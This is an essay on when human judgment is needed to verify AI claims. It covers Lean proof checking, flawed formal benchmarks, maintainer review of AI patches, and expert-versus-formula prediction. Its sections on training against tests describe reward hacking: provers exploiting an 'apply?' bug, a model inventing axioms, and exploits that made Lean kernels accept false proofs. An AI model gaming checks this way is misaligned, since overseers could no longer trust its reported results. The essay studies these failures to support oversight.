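# When humans should stay in the verification loop: human judgment as the check on value claims and on empirical claims no machine can test

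## What it takes to check a claim

Verification means finding out whether a claim holds. In artificial intelligence, a program might run code to see if it crashes, or people might read a chatbot's answers and mark them good or bad. This usually happens in a cycle called the verification loop. An AI system produces a claim or an action, a person or program checks it, and the result determines what people accept, what they correct and what goes back into the system's training.

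Computers now do much of the checking. A program can check a mathematical proof line by line, and tomorrow's weather will show whether a forecast of rain was right. For other claims, every check found so far depends at some point on what people think. Some people who build and study AI systems hold that human judgment is irreplaceable for these claims. Others suspect that people are holding on to a job that machines would do better. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because a person can do several different things in a check, so it helps to consider them separately.

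### The parts of a check

Suppose a developer claims that a bookshop's website adds up its customers' baskets correctly. Checking this requires the claim itself, a standard (these baskets must come to these totals), and a procedure that applies the standard, here a script that fills baskets and compares totals. Someone is also entitled to set or revise the standard, in this case the shop's owner. If the owner decides tomorrow that discounts come off before tax, some totals that were correct under the old standard will be wrong under the new one.

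A mechanical check, or oracle, is a procedure that returns its verdict by fixed rules or by observing an outcome, with no human judgment at the moment of checking. Its specification is the exact statement of what it tests for. Many mechanical checks are partial oracles, meaning they cover only part of what people want. The bookshop's script is a partial oracle because a checkout can add up the total correctly and still charge the wrong card.

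Even when a check runs without people, people still shape the tests and data it uses. Alperen Keles, writing about software verification, asks whether two people would ever come up with exactly the same tests for the same system, and clearly expects the answer to be no. Florian Jaton, who spent 30 months embedded with AI teams, makes a similar point about data in *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. The "ground truth" that engineers score an algorithm against is a dataset that somebody built, often with labels that people attached by hand. Jaton calls such datasets "limited and arbitrary". That seems about right for comments that annotators have sorted into rude and polite, but too strong for an arithmetic answer key.

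### Four claims, and what could show them false

Consider four claims that an AI system might make, or that somebody might make about its work.

The claim "This file proves the theorem" is false if one step of the proof does not follow. If the file is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, the computer can find such a step as soon as it has the file.

A failed test can show at once that a patch, a small change to a program, does not fix a bug, but a passed test is much weaker evidence that it does. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) formalizes this asymmetry. It distinguishes $r^*$, the true correctness of a solution, which nobody observes during training, from $r$, the result of the available error-detecting checks. Those checks test conditions that are necessary for correctness but not sufficient. So $r = 0$ is evidence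 that the patch is wrong, while $r = 1$ means only that the checks found no faults. The patch may still have a fault that nobody thought to test for, such as mishandling an unusual time zone, which may not surface until a year later.

The claim "This policy lowers the risk of catastrophe over thirty years" takes thirty years to test, and even then the outcome settles little. If the policy cuts the risk from 10% to 5%, the chance of thirty years without a catastrophe rises only from 90% to 95%, so getting through them safely would barely favor the claim. A catastrophe wouldn't refute it either, because the claim is about a risk, and we can't rerun history to measure how often a catastrophe would happen.

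A program can test the claim "This answer treats the user with respect" by searching the answer for insults today, but an answer without insults may still be condescending. The evidence against the claim would presumably be someone's reaction, but people disagree about whether that should be the user's first reaction, the user's reaction a week later, or the reaction of other people who see the exchange. Prewitt (2024), in *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?*, describes a common way around such disputes, which is to substitute a related but different question that can be measured. For example, one asks whether most moviegoers reported thinking *Oppenheimer* is a great film instead of asking whether it is one.

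### What people contribute

Human judgment can have a constitutive role, meaning that people's endorsement, under suitable conditions, is part of what makes a claim true. For example, when a comedian's joke amuses an audience, their amusement is what makes the joke funny to them, rather than evidence of some further fact that they might all have missed.

The conditions under which people judge matter. If an audience couldn't hear the punchline, its reaction doesn't show that the joke was bad. The philosopher Crispin Wright worked out such conditions in detail for color, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* lists them: good light, a clear view, normal eyesight, attention, and a grasp of the relevant color concept. Wright prefers to speak of judgments rather than raw reactions because the relevant experiences already depend on the concepts a person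 has, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Sentimentalism* explains.

When a doctor reads an X-ray, whether the bone is broken doesn't depend on what the doctor or anyone else thinks, and surgery may prove the doctor wrong. The doctor's judgment serves as fallible evidence about the bone, so the case for relying on it weakens if a better way to detect breaks comes along.

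The contrast between these two roles goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that an action is pious if and only if the gods love it, but they disagree about which half explains the other. Wright calls this the "order of determination". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general pattern: a thing x has a quality F if and only if a subject S judges, under certain conditions, that it does. Both sides can accept that formula, so a perfect track record does not show which role a judge has. A radiologist who was never wrong would satisfy the formula for broken bones, but the breaks would still explain the radiologist's judgments.

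A judge's ruling binds the parties even if the judge has misread the evidence, because the judge is entitled to decide. A person or institution has this authority role when it may settle the matter or must answer for the decision, whether or not it judges best. In his 1953 concurrence in *Brown v. Allen*, Justice Robert Jackson wrote of the U.S. Supreme Court, "we are infallible only because we are final," and said that a court above it would reverse a good share of its reversals.

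One person can hold more than one role. A software maintainer who reviews a patch gives evidence about whether it works and also has the authority to reject it. For the thirty-year policy, forecasters supply evidence and a legislature decides, but what counts as a catastrophe depends at least partly on what people care about. The claim about respect is harder to classify because it is unclear whether the people consulted are more like the audience or the doctor.

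Researchers can measure how well people perform in the evidential role when they have reference answers to compare against. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 people recruited online judged the accuracy of sentences from a set of 1,918 written by Google's Gemini models. Individual ratings matched the reference labels 75.1% of the time, a majority vote among the raters matched 80.6%, and an AI rater with a search engine matched 87.7%. The reference labels came from other human raters whose work the team considered high in quality. So although the AI rater matched the labels more often than the people being tested, people also supplied the grounding signal, the source of verdicts against which all the other checks are calibrated.

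### When checking is cheaper than producing

Checking work is worthwhile only if it takes less effort than doing the work again, as it often does. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of sudoku in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A solver may have to try many candidates, while a checker only has to read the filled grid. Other tasks take about as much effort to check as to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, for example, means adding them again. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Similarly, anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years.

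How easy a claim is to check seems to depend on how much of the evidence comes with the answer. A finished sudoku includes everything needed to check it, while a recommended diet includes none of the evidence. Claims about all cases are also hard to check. Showing that a program has a security hole takes one demonstration, but showing that it has none means covering every input an attacker might try. Wei gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build but which any layperson can quickly see is working. A layperson can quickly see whether the pictures load, but not whether the site keeps private messages private, and a builder who wanted to hide a flaw would put it where laypeople don't look.

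Work done beforehand can make later checks easy. An answer key does this for a mathematics contest, as Wei points out, and a thorough set of tests does it for a programming exercise. That preparation can take a lot of effort. The University of Washington's *Lecture* on verification cites an estimate that proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification took 25 to 30 person-years, and that doing it again would take about 10.

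Without such preparation, experts have to read the work themselves. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, considers an AI that drafts a contract of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that the text achieves what their clients wanted. A single rating would therefore be prohibitively expensive, and training an AI model takes a great many of them.

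### Training on ratings and training on checks

Developers use checks to train models through reinforcement learning. The model makes an attempt, the attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Methods differ in where the score comes from.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the verdict on an answer comes from people, mostly indirectly. Raters compare answers and choose the one they prefer. A second AI model learns from those choices to predict which answers people would favor, and its predictions are used to train the original model on far more answers than any group of raters could read. The second model is a proxy judge, an AI model trained or prompted to predict the verdict people would give. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the statistical problem as estimating a hidden reward from noisy preferences. The estimate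 has errors, and a model trained against it long enough may learn to exploit them.

In training with verifiable rewards, a program scores the model's answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that for many tasks, it is hard to demonstrate how to reach the right answer but easy to check it. The model attempts a mathematics problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the approaches that produced correct answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the objective as the average score minus a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. It lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions that a database can answer, and games as domains where such rewards apply.

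The same guide says the method's key advantage is that there is no learned judge to fool, and that the only remaining failure is a solution that passes the check without being correct. That failure still matters, because it is exactly what can go wrong with the patch. Checks can also reject correct answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the comparison of final answers simple but brittle, because a model may solve the problem and lose the point for writing the answer in an unexpected format. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the signal is often less noisy than human preference, but that exploration can be difficult, because correct attempts at a hard problem may be so rare that the model seldom gets anything to learn from.

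Verifiable rewards have nevertheless spread fastest in mathematics and code, mostly because answers there are easy to check. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these fields, where parsing a formula or running a test gives a quick and exact result, with healthcare and large-scale engineering, where evaluation is expensive and often depends on the judgment of a person or another model. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy considers verifiability the best predictor of what AI will learn to do well, because it determines how far a model can practice. His conditions for practice, quoted in Willison (2025), are that the model can start the task afresh, make many attempts, and be rewarded for them. A programming exercise meets all three conditions, while the thirty-year policy meets none.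 A conversation with a user can be restarted and repeated, at least with simulated users, but it is hard to reward.

Wei proposes a "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily its solutions can be checked. Wei's evidence is that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But Wei also notes that a benchmark without a quick and reliable check would struggle to become popular, so the evidence partly reflects which benchmarks people adopt. Wei's first condition for a verifiable task is "objective truth", defined as everyone agreeing on what good solutions are. People don't agree on what counts as respectful, so claims about respect fail this condition no matter how quickly they can be checked.

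In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) draw a different line, between two kinds of human feedback. They object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert scores an action before anyone has seen its consequences, and want "grounded" rewards that arise from the environment, which may include people. An expert who scores a cake recipe on paper is prejudging it, while someone who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty provides a grounded reward. The expert predicts whether the cake will be good, and the eater's enjoyment largely settles that question.

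### Irreplaceable, or merely cherished

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, in the blog post *Human-AI Complementarity*, hold that people are by definition the source of information about human values. Replying to a reader on the group's behalf, Sophie Bridgers explains that a human value has to be one that humans actually hold, so an AI's action is out of line with human values if no human would endorse it even under the best conditions for judging. She grants that people can be poor at stating what they value, especially in a hurry, and concludes only that some human input must confirm the result. Prewitt reaches a similar conclusion from the premise that human value judgments are fallible and there is nothing outside them to check them against. A chess player who learns from an engine can see the results on the board, but a person who defers to a machine about right and wrong has no sure way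 to tell whether their judgment is getting better or worse. The case for human judgment about distant events is more modest. The outcome isn't known yet, and somebody has to weigh the reasons in the meantime.

The charge of sentimentality is that people defend their own judgment because they are attached to it, even where something else does better. The charge predates chatbots. In *The Ethics of Using or Not Using Statistical Prediction Rules*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes observed that professionals often believe they must "exercise judgment" in decisions critical to other people's lives, although roughly 150 studies had established that statistical rules do better. Silver and Sutton add that relying on human prejudgement usually limits what an AI system can achieve, since the system cannot discover a better strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. The charge also applies to judgments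 about values. Charlie Steiner, the reader Bridgers was answering under *Human-AI Complementarity*, accepts that humans are the source of information about human values but denies that they must therefore take part in the review. He argues that a committee reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, and that an AI that could accurately predict the committee's verdict could use the prediction as feedback without the committee meeting.

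## What a mechanical check settles and what it leaves to people

Machines check mathematical proofs better than they check anything else, so the suspicion that people are holding on to a checking job machines could do is most plausible there. But people still do part of the work. We can see which part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis released in November 2026, because the people who verified it wrote down what they relied on at each step.

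### How Lean checks a proof

Before Lean can check a proof, someone has to write the theorem's statement as code. Terms in the statement, such as "prime number", are also defined in code, mostly in Mathlib, a large library that Lean's users maintain. The proof is a chain of logical steps that ends at the statement. Authors rarely write every step themselves. They call tactics, small programs that fill in the steps, and then a program called the kernel checks the finished chain and accepts or rejects it. A buggy tactic usually does no harm, because the kernel rejects the bad steps.

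Every proof also starts from axioms, assumptions that nobody proves. Lean's logic has three standard ones. An author can add more, and can even "prove" a theorem in one line by adding the theorem itself as an axiom. Lean's placeholder for an unfinished proof, called "sorry", works as an axiom too, so a careful reader has Lean list the axioms behind a theorem and looks for anything beyond the standard three. The kernel checks only whether the proof is valid. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, distinguishes this from the question of what the theorem's statement means.

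Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives two lines of code that seem to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and all $n \geq 3$. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false, even though it compiles. Someone would discover this mistake as soon as they tried to prove the statement and couldn't. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is harder to notice, because the proof succeeds.

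### Four checks on the Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function takes a complex number and returns another. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read closely. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, using four criteria from the Xena post.

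One criterion is that the Lean statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already had a definition, which Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces. In ordinary notation it says that for every complex number $s$,

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s \neq -2(n+1)\ \text{for all } n \in \mathbb{N},\quad s \neq 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

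Someone who knows both Lean and number theory can check this line quickly. Because the natural numbers start at 0, the expression $-2(n+1)$ gives exactly −2, −4, −6 and so on, so the convention that spoils the Fermat statement causes no problem here. The condition $s \neq 1$ excludes a point where the zeta function is undefined in ordinary mathematics but has a value in Lean, which requires every function to have a value everywhere. The communities say they trust the definition because experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.

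The code also has to compile. Dozens of people reported that it did, and Sutherland's log shows 175,187 modules compiling without an error.

A library could compile and still prove a theorem that only resembles the intended one. To rule that out, members of the community wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two programs, comparator and con-leche, then confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library matches that statement exactly.

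Finally, the proof has to be valid. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did several kernels that other people wrote in other programming languages. One of these, nanoda, needed 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Sutherland also confirmed that the main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. An older version of con-leche gave no verdict because it did not support one construction in the proof, and a person had to recognize that this was not a rejection.

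So programs settled compilation, matching and validity, and people vouched for the statement. Mathematicians had long agreed on what "the Riemann hypothesis" means, so the experts only had to judge whether the code means the same. Existing theorems in the Mathlib library also provided some evidence. If Mathlib's zeta function were the wrong function, it would probably conflict with those theorems, such as the one that gives its value at 2 as $\pi^2/6$.

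### Bugs in the kernel

Earlier in 2026, de Moura, who created Lean, described the kernel on a slide as the one thing that AI agents trained by reinforcement learning "can't fake". On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about number sequences generated by a simple rule. Openwall (2026) reported that both the official kernel and nanoda accepted it. The file exploited a flaw in how the kernel handled certain nested definitions, which made it possible to prove anything.

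The release notes that came with the fix, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), add that the exploit worked even through comparator. They also report that nanoda did not share the official kernel's flaw but had an unrelated one, and that Kumar had shown that a single proof could exploit both. Two independently written checkers are unlikely to make the same mistake about an honest proof, but their independence gives much less protection against someone looking for a proof that both will wrongly accept.

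De Moura wrote in his postmortem, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, that the developers pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report. The bug was one of several that summer. Patrick Hulin had found another kernel bug days earlier with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). The September release, described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), closed three more routes to a proof of a contradiction. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found all three with the company's internal models. Each needed a deliberately constructed input, so they posed little risk to mathematicians checking their own work, but more to anyone checking work from a stranger or an AI.

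Lean's developers responded by proving properties of the checker. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under heavy supervision from Joachim Breitner. Whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory itself contains one. The argument is slightly circular, since the official kernel checked the consistency proof. A bug in Lean's compiler could also undermine con-leche, so Breitner used AI to translate it into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. Both versions accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That leaves rather little doubt that the proof is valid, but a verified kernel, like any other, will accept a valid proof of a theorem that was badly translated into Lean.

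### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

*A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, 2026) describes a project on the prime number theorem that needed an inequality containing $n^{3/2}$. The coding assistant GitHub Copilot translated the inequality into Lean, and AlphaProof, a theorem-proving AI, quickly proved it. But division of natural numbers in Lean drops the remainder, so 3/2 became 1 and $n^{3/2}$ became $n^1$. Lean's kernel correctly accepted the proof, but the inequality was not the one the project needed. Tao took the blame for not reviewing the translation carefully enough, since it compiled and "looked" right.

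Tao considers this a minor setback, because somebody would have discovered the mistake when they tried to use the inequality later in the project. He calls such errors ultimately self-correcting, provided that the final theorems are stated correctly. That condition matters because no later step would expose a misstated final theorem. He also points out that a person who translates a lemma by hand may notice that it is suspiciously easy to prove, and that an AI tool may not.

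In a benchmark, every problem is a final theorem. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checkers over five widely used sets of Lean problems, in 13 versions totaling about 10,000 problems. The checkers produced 4,833 findings, most of them only warnings, such as that a formula divides by a number that might be zero (Lean defines the result as zero). Another 398 findings come with a mechanical certificate that something is wrong, such as a counterexample or a set of assumptions that contradict each other. These numbers are not an error rate, because several of the versions are copies of each other, and 208 of the 398 come from a single benchmark where the checkers also found 199 improper axioms.

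*Ground False*, an audit of the undergraduate mathematics benchmark ProofNet, gives a better idea of how often the statements themselves are wrong. It combined Lean checks, an AI judge and human review, and found that 204 of 367 formalizations were unfaithful to the original problem. Of these, 104 were mathematically false, and the other 100 were not false but stated something different. The automatic checkers that Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran certified only five faults in the original ProofNet. The two teams may have used slightly different versions, but it seems clear that simple checkers miss most of the faults that a closer review finds. The share of unfaithful statements also varies by benchmark, from 4.8% to 60% in six others, which *Ground False* attributes mainly to how carefully people had curated them.

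Whether a translation is faithful is sometimes a matter of opinion. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) shows a ProofNet problem that should cover both real and complex numbers, though the released Lean version covers only complex ones. ProofNet's creators published that version as correct, but later annotators judged it unfaithful.

These faults can distort scores in either direction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues repaired 20 statements that had been impossible to prove. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, but after the repairs one solved three and the other solved two. A statement that leaves out half the problem makes a prover look better than it is.

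New research has the same problem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. According to the Xena post, 290 theorems in them come with Lean code, but in about 38 of these cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. The post notes that OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who sees "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code covers the main theorem. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) also says that many of the papers differ from their Lean versions in subtle or significant ways.

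In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language, on 700 problems listed as open in an online database of Paul Erdős's questions. Aletheia's built-in verifier accepted 212 answers, and mathematicians were able to grade 200 of them. They judged 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of those 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

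An AI is most likely to solve problems that are trivial as written, so a search through hundreds of open problems will tend to turn up the misstated ones. The fact that 50 of 63 correct answers missed the point therefore doesn't mean that four fifths of the database is misstated. Many of the misreadings also look avoidable. Most often, Aletheia had mixed up two valid meanings of a technical term because nobody had given it the conventions explained on the database's website.

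Problem 75 was harder. The database had copied it accurately from one of Erdős's papers, and the team learned from outside experts that Erdős's own wording was flawed. The correct version is the one Erdős intended, and experts can provide evidence of his intention that outweighs even what he wrote.

In *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem*, a discussion Asher (2026) opened, Joseph Myers says that having the AI formalize its own work in Lean could help tell the 137 flawed answers from the 63 correct ones, but would help less with deciding whether a correct answer is interesting. Kevin Barreto, who worked on the project, replied that he had pushed for formalization but lost the argument because of the effort needed to verify the statements.

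### How little is left to read

Defenders of formal proof can acknowledge all of these failures and still argue that people were reading the wrong things, or not reading at all. Once a statement is in a trusted library, a program can confirm that a proof is for that statement, and a verified kernel can check the proof itself. A person then has to read only the statement, once.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, is a benchmark of 68 open conjectures stated in Lean. Fifty of the statements came from an existing library, and Bloom chose the best version when there were several. An automated pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom, who runs the Erdős database, reviewed each of them. Any AI can now attempt the problems without anyone reading its proofs. Comparator accepts a submission only if its statement, and every definition the statement depends on, is identical to the trusted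 copy, so an AI can't make a theorem trivial by redefining a term.

The part left for people to check is sometimes longer than a few lines. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. According to Xena, the theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most exotic ones carefully. The post says that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is evidence against a garbled list of groups, which would most likely make the theorem false, but it offers no protection against a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove.

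Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, generalizes this arrangement into a rule for overseeing AI, that the verifier should check the answer and the human should check the question. A person needs to confirm that the Lean statement is Fermat's Last Theorem, but doesn't need to follow the proof, which runs to hundreds of pages. Miranda admits that this requires understanding the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, so someone who skims will still be fooled.

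AI models can help check the question too, but so far they have worked better as screeners than as judges. On 92 problems chosen partly because many had known errors, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors that Ammanamanchi and colleagues had labels for, but only 24% of its flags were correct. It was much better at noticing missing conditions than mistranslated goals or premises. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested AI models on logic puzzles written in English and found that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes mistranslated the premises in ways that an AI judge did not detect.

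Translation also seems to fail more often where the original is wrong. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, and a Lean version containing the slip wouldn't compile. The system kept revising the code until it compiled, which removed the mistake a checker should have found.

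Most of the models in these tests are about a year old, and newer ones may do better. Miranda doesn't know whether machines will learn to ask the right question, but suspects that if they don't, it will be because knowing what a human wants may be inseparable from being human. That seems too strong for theorems, since experts work out what Erdős meant by a problem from his papers and related results, which an AI can also read. The evidence on translation has no bearing on which theorems are worth proving.

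### Tests that cover part of what people want

A theorem's statement can cover everything people want from the theorem, but software rarely has a specification that complete. People write tests for some of the behavior they care about and rely on reviewers for the rest.

METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared tests with human review of the same code. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed all of the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and found none that a project could have used as it was. The four that had passed the tests mostly lacked adequate documentation or tests of their own, and the staff estimated that they would need about 26 more minutes of work on average. The sample was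 very small, and METR's own staff did the reviewing.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by AI models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. On average, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests.

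The comparison depends on how METR adjusted the AI's acceptance rates. METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only about 68% of them, so METR divided the AI's rates by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted therefore scored 50%. Without the adjustment, the gap is about 35 points. The comparison is also limited because the agents had one attempt and none of the feedback that human developers usually get. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap for current models may be quite different.

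Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code, which better tests could have caught. Others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The maintainer who rejects those is applying the project's own standard, which maintainers set, more than detecting a hidden fault. A program can enforce the parts of that standard that someone has written down, such as the formatting rules.

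Measuring code can be a better way to check claims about its performance than reviewing it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) timed 30 changes that AI agents had written to make software faster and that maintainers had accepted. Nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Most of the accompanying tests would also have passed on the old code. The maintainers would have learned more about speed by running the program before and after each change than by reading the code.

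Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that developers often write tests to validate one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well. METR checked 27 issues for such cases and found only one.

### Training against the test

A test suite that works well as an occasional check may work badly as a training target. If 10% of a model's attempts solve a task and pass its tests, 1% pass through a loophole without solving it, and the rest fail, then ten of every eleven passing attempts are real solutions. If training makes all passing attempts more likely by the same factor until every attempt passes, that ratio stays the same, but the share of all attempts that use the loophole rises from 1% to about 9%.

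On a harder task, where only 0.1% of attempts solve it correctly and 1% find the loophole, the same training would produce a model that uses the loophole ten times out of eleven. The problem may be worse in practice, because one loophole can earn rewards on many tasks, while a correct solution usually earns them on one. When a model learns to collect the reward without doing the intended task, researchers call it reward hacking.

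Even in Lean, a bug present until version 4.20.0 allowed a tactic called "apply?" to report success on a theorem that the kernel had never properly checked. At least three proofs claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug, according to Ammanamanchi and colleagues. They conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that increases their reward. Three proofs are weak evidence for such a broad claim, and the kernel bugs of summer 2026 were mostly found by people using AI to look for bugs, which is different from a model finding one by chance in training.

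*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* offers some evidence against the worry that models will cheat by changing the translation of a puzzle until the proof works. It reports that this was rare when a model translated and proved in one go, even under conditions meant to encourage it. When the two stages were separate, GPT-5 did invent axioms while proving, but comparing the output of the two stages exposed them.

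Keeping the tests secret helps, and METR did so in its 2025 study, but several of the agent's runs still found the human developer's finished solution on GitHub, and METR had to exclude those runs. All Lean proofs go through the same few kernels, so fixing a kernel bug protects every theorem at once. In ordinary software, each project's test suite has its own loopholes, which usually have to be found and closed separately.

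### Proofs about the physical world

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the testing tool Hypothesis, argues against relying on proofs of safety to make up for weak tests. One prominent proposal combines a world model, which describes how the relevant part of the world behaves; a specification of what counts as safe; and a verifier that proves the AI will meet the specification if the world model is right. Hatfield-Dodds objects that someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world well enough.

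His example is a proposal to make DNA synthesis machines prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. A proof would need a formal account of what any piece of DNA might do in a human body. Biologists don't know what much of human DNA does, and he says the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

He likes formal verification and wants it used as one method among several. His objection also has less force where the relevant part of the world is simple. Engineers can describe how an elevator's doors and motor behave in a short model and test that model on a real elevator as often as they like, so a proof that the elevator never moves with its doors open would be worth having. With a new piece of DNA, or an AI system used by millions of people, nobody can run most of the tests that would show where a model of its effects is wrong.

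Checking a world model therefore differs from checking the statement of a theorem. An expert can read Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis and tell whether it matches what mathematicians mean, but no expert can tell from reading a model of the human body that it omits an effect biologists have yet to discover.

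## The case against keeping people where a machine can check

Lean can check a proof as soon as it has the file, but many claims can only be checked later. Monday's hurricane forecast for Friday can't be checked until Friday, and until then people have to trust a forecaster or a computer model. The storm is the oracle, and the forecaster and the model both provide evidence about what it will do. Because the outcome soon becomes known, anyone can track how often each is right and see which to trust next time.

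Researchers have kept such scores for about a century, and the results support a blunt argument against human review:

1. When outcomes become known, rules and models usually turn out to have predicted them at least as well as experts with the same information.
2. When a model predicts better than people do, giving a person the final say usually lowers accuracy.
3. Human review takes time and money.
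4. So where a machine can do the checking, insisting on human review serves people's comfort and not the truth.

The philosophers Bishop and Trout think experts should sometimes give their cases to a bright child with a simple formula and accept whatever answer the child gets. They add that discovering the formula takes some expertise.

### Rules against experts

In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 1,000 men who had come before the Illinois Parole Board. His rule gave each man a point for each of 21 favorable factors, such as having held a job, and predicted success for anyone with at least ten points. Two prison psychiatrists also judged the men. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that when the rule predicted success, it was right 86% of the time, against 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. When it predicted a violation, it was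 right 51% of the time, against 30% and 51%. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the rule made a prediction for every man.

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected this and about a dozen similar comparisons in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Clinical prediction was his term for whatever informal process goes on in a specialist's head, and statistical prediction was his term for using a rule based on how often things happened in the past. He compared the two only on questions with a few possible answers, and only when both used the same data. The statistical rules were rarely worse and often much better.

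Later studies mostly agreed. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues combined studies of human health and behavior and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. It did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Recht reports that mechanical methods clearly won 46% of the 136 predictions covered, experts clearly won fewer than 6%, and the other 48% were close. So mechanical methods usually match or beat experts, but in the roughly half of comparisons that were close, the case for using them has to rest on their being cheaper.

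The rules can be simple. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares two ways of predicting how professors at the University of Oregon would rate psychology students who had been in the program for a while. The admissions committee's earlier ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the professors' ratings. An equally weighted sum of a test score, college grades and the selectivity of the college, all put on a common scale, had a correlation of 0.48. The committee's figure is rough because Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students to calculate it, but equal weights also beat the average judge in the four other data sets he presents.

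Dawes and a colleague even tried formulas with random weights, keeping only the direction of each variable, so that better grades always counted in a student's favor. On average, these formulas beat the average judge in four of the five data sets and tied in the fifth. In a separate study, 43 bank loan officers tried to identify which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They classified 74% of the firms correctly on average. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly, and only nine of the officers did better.

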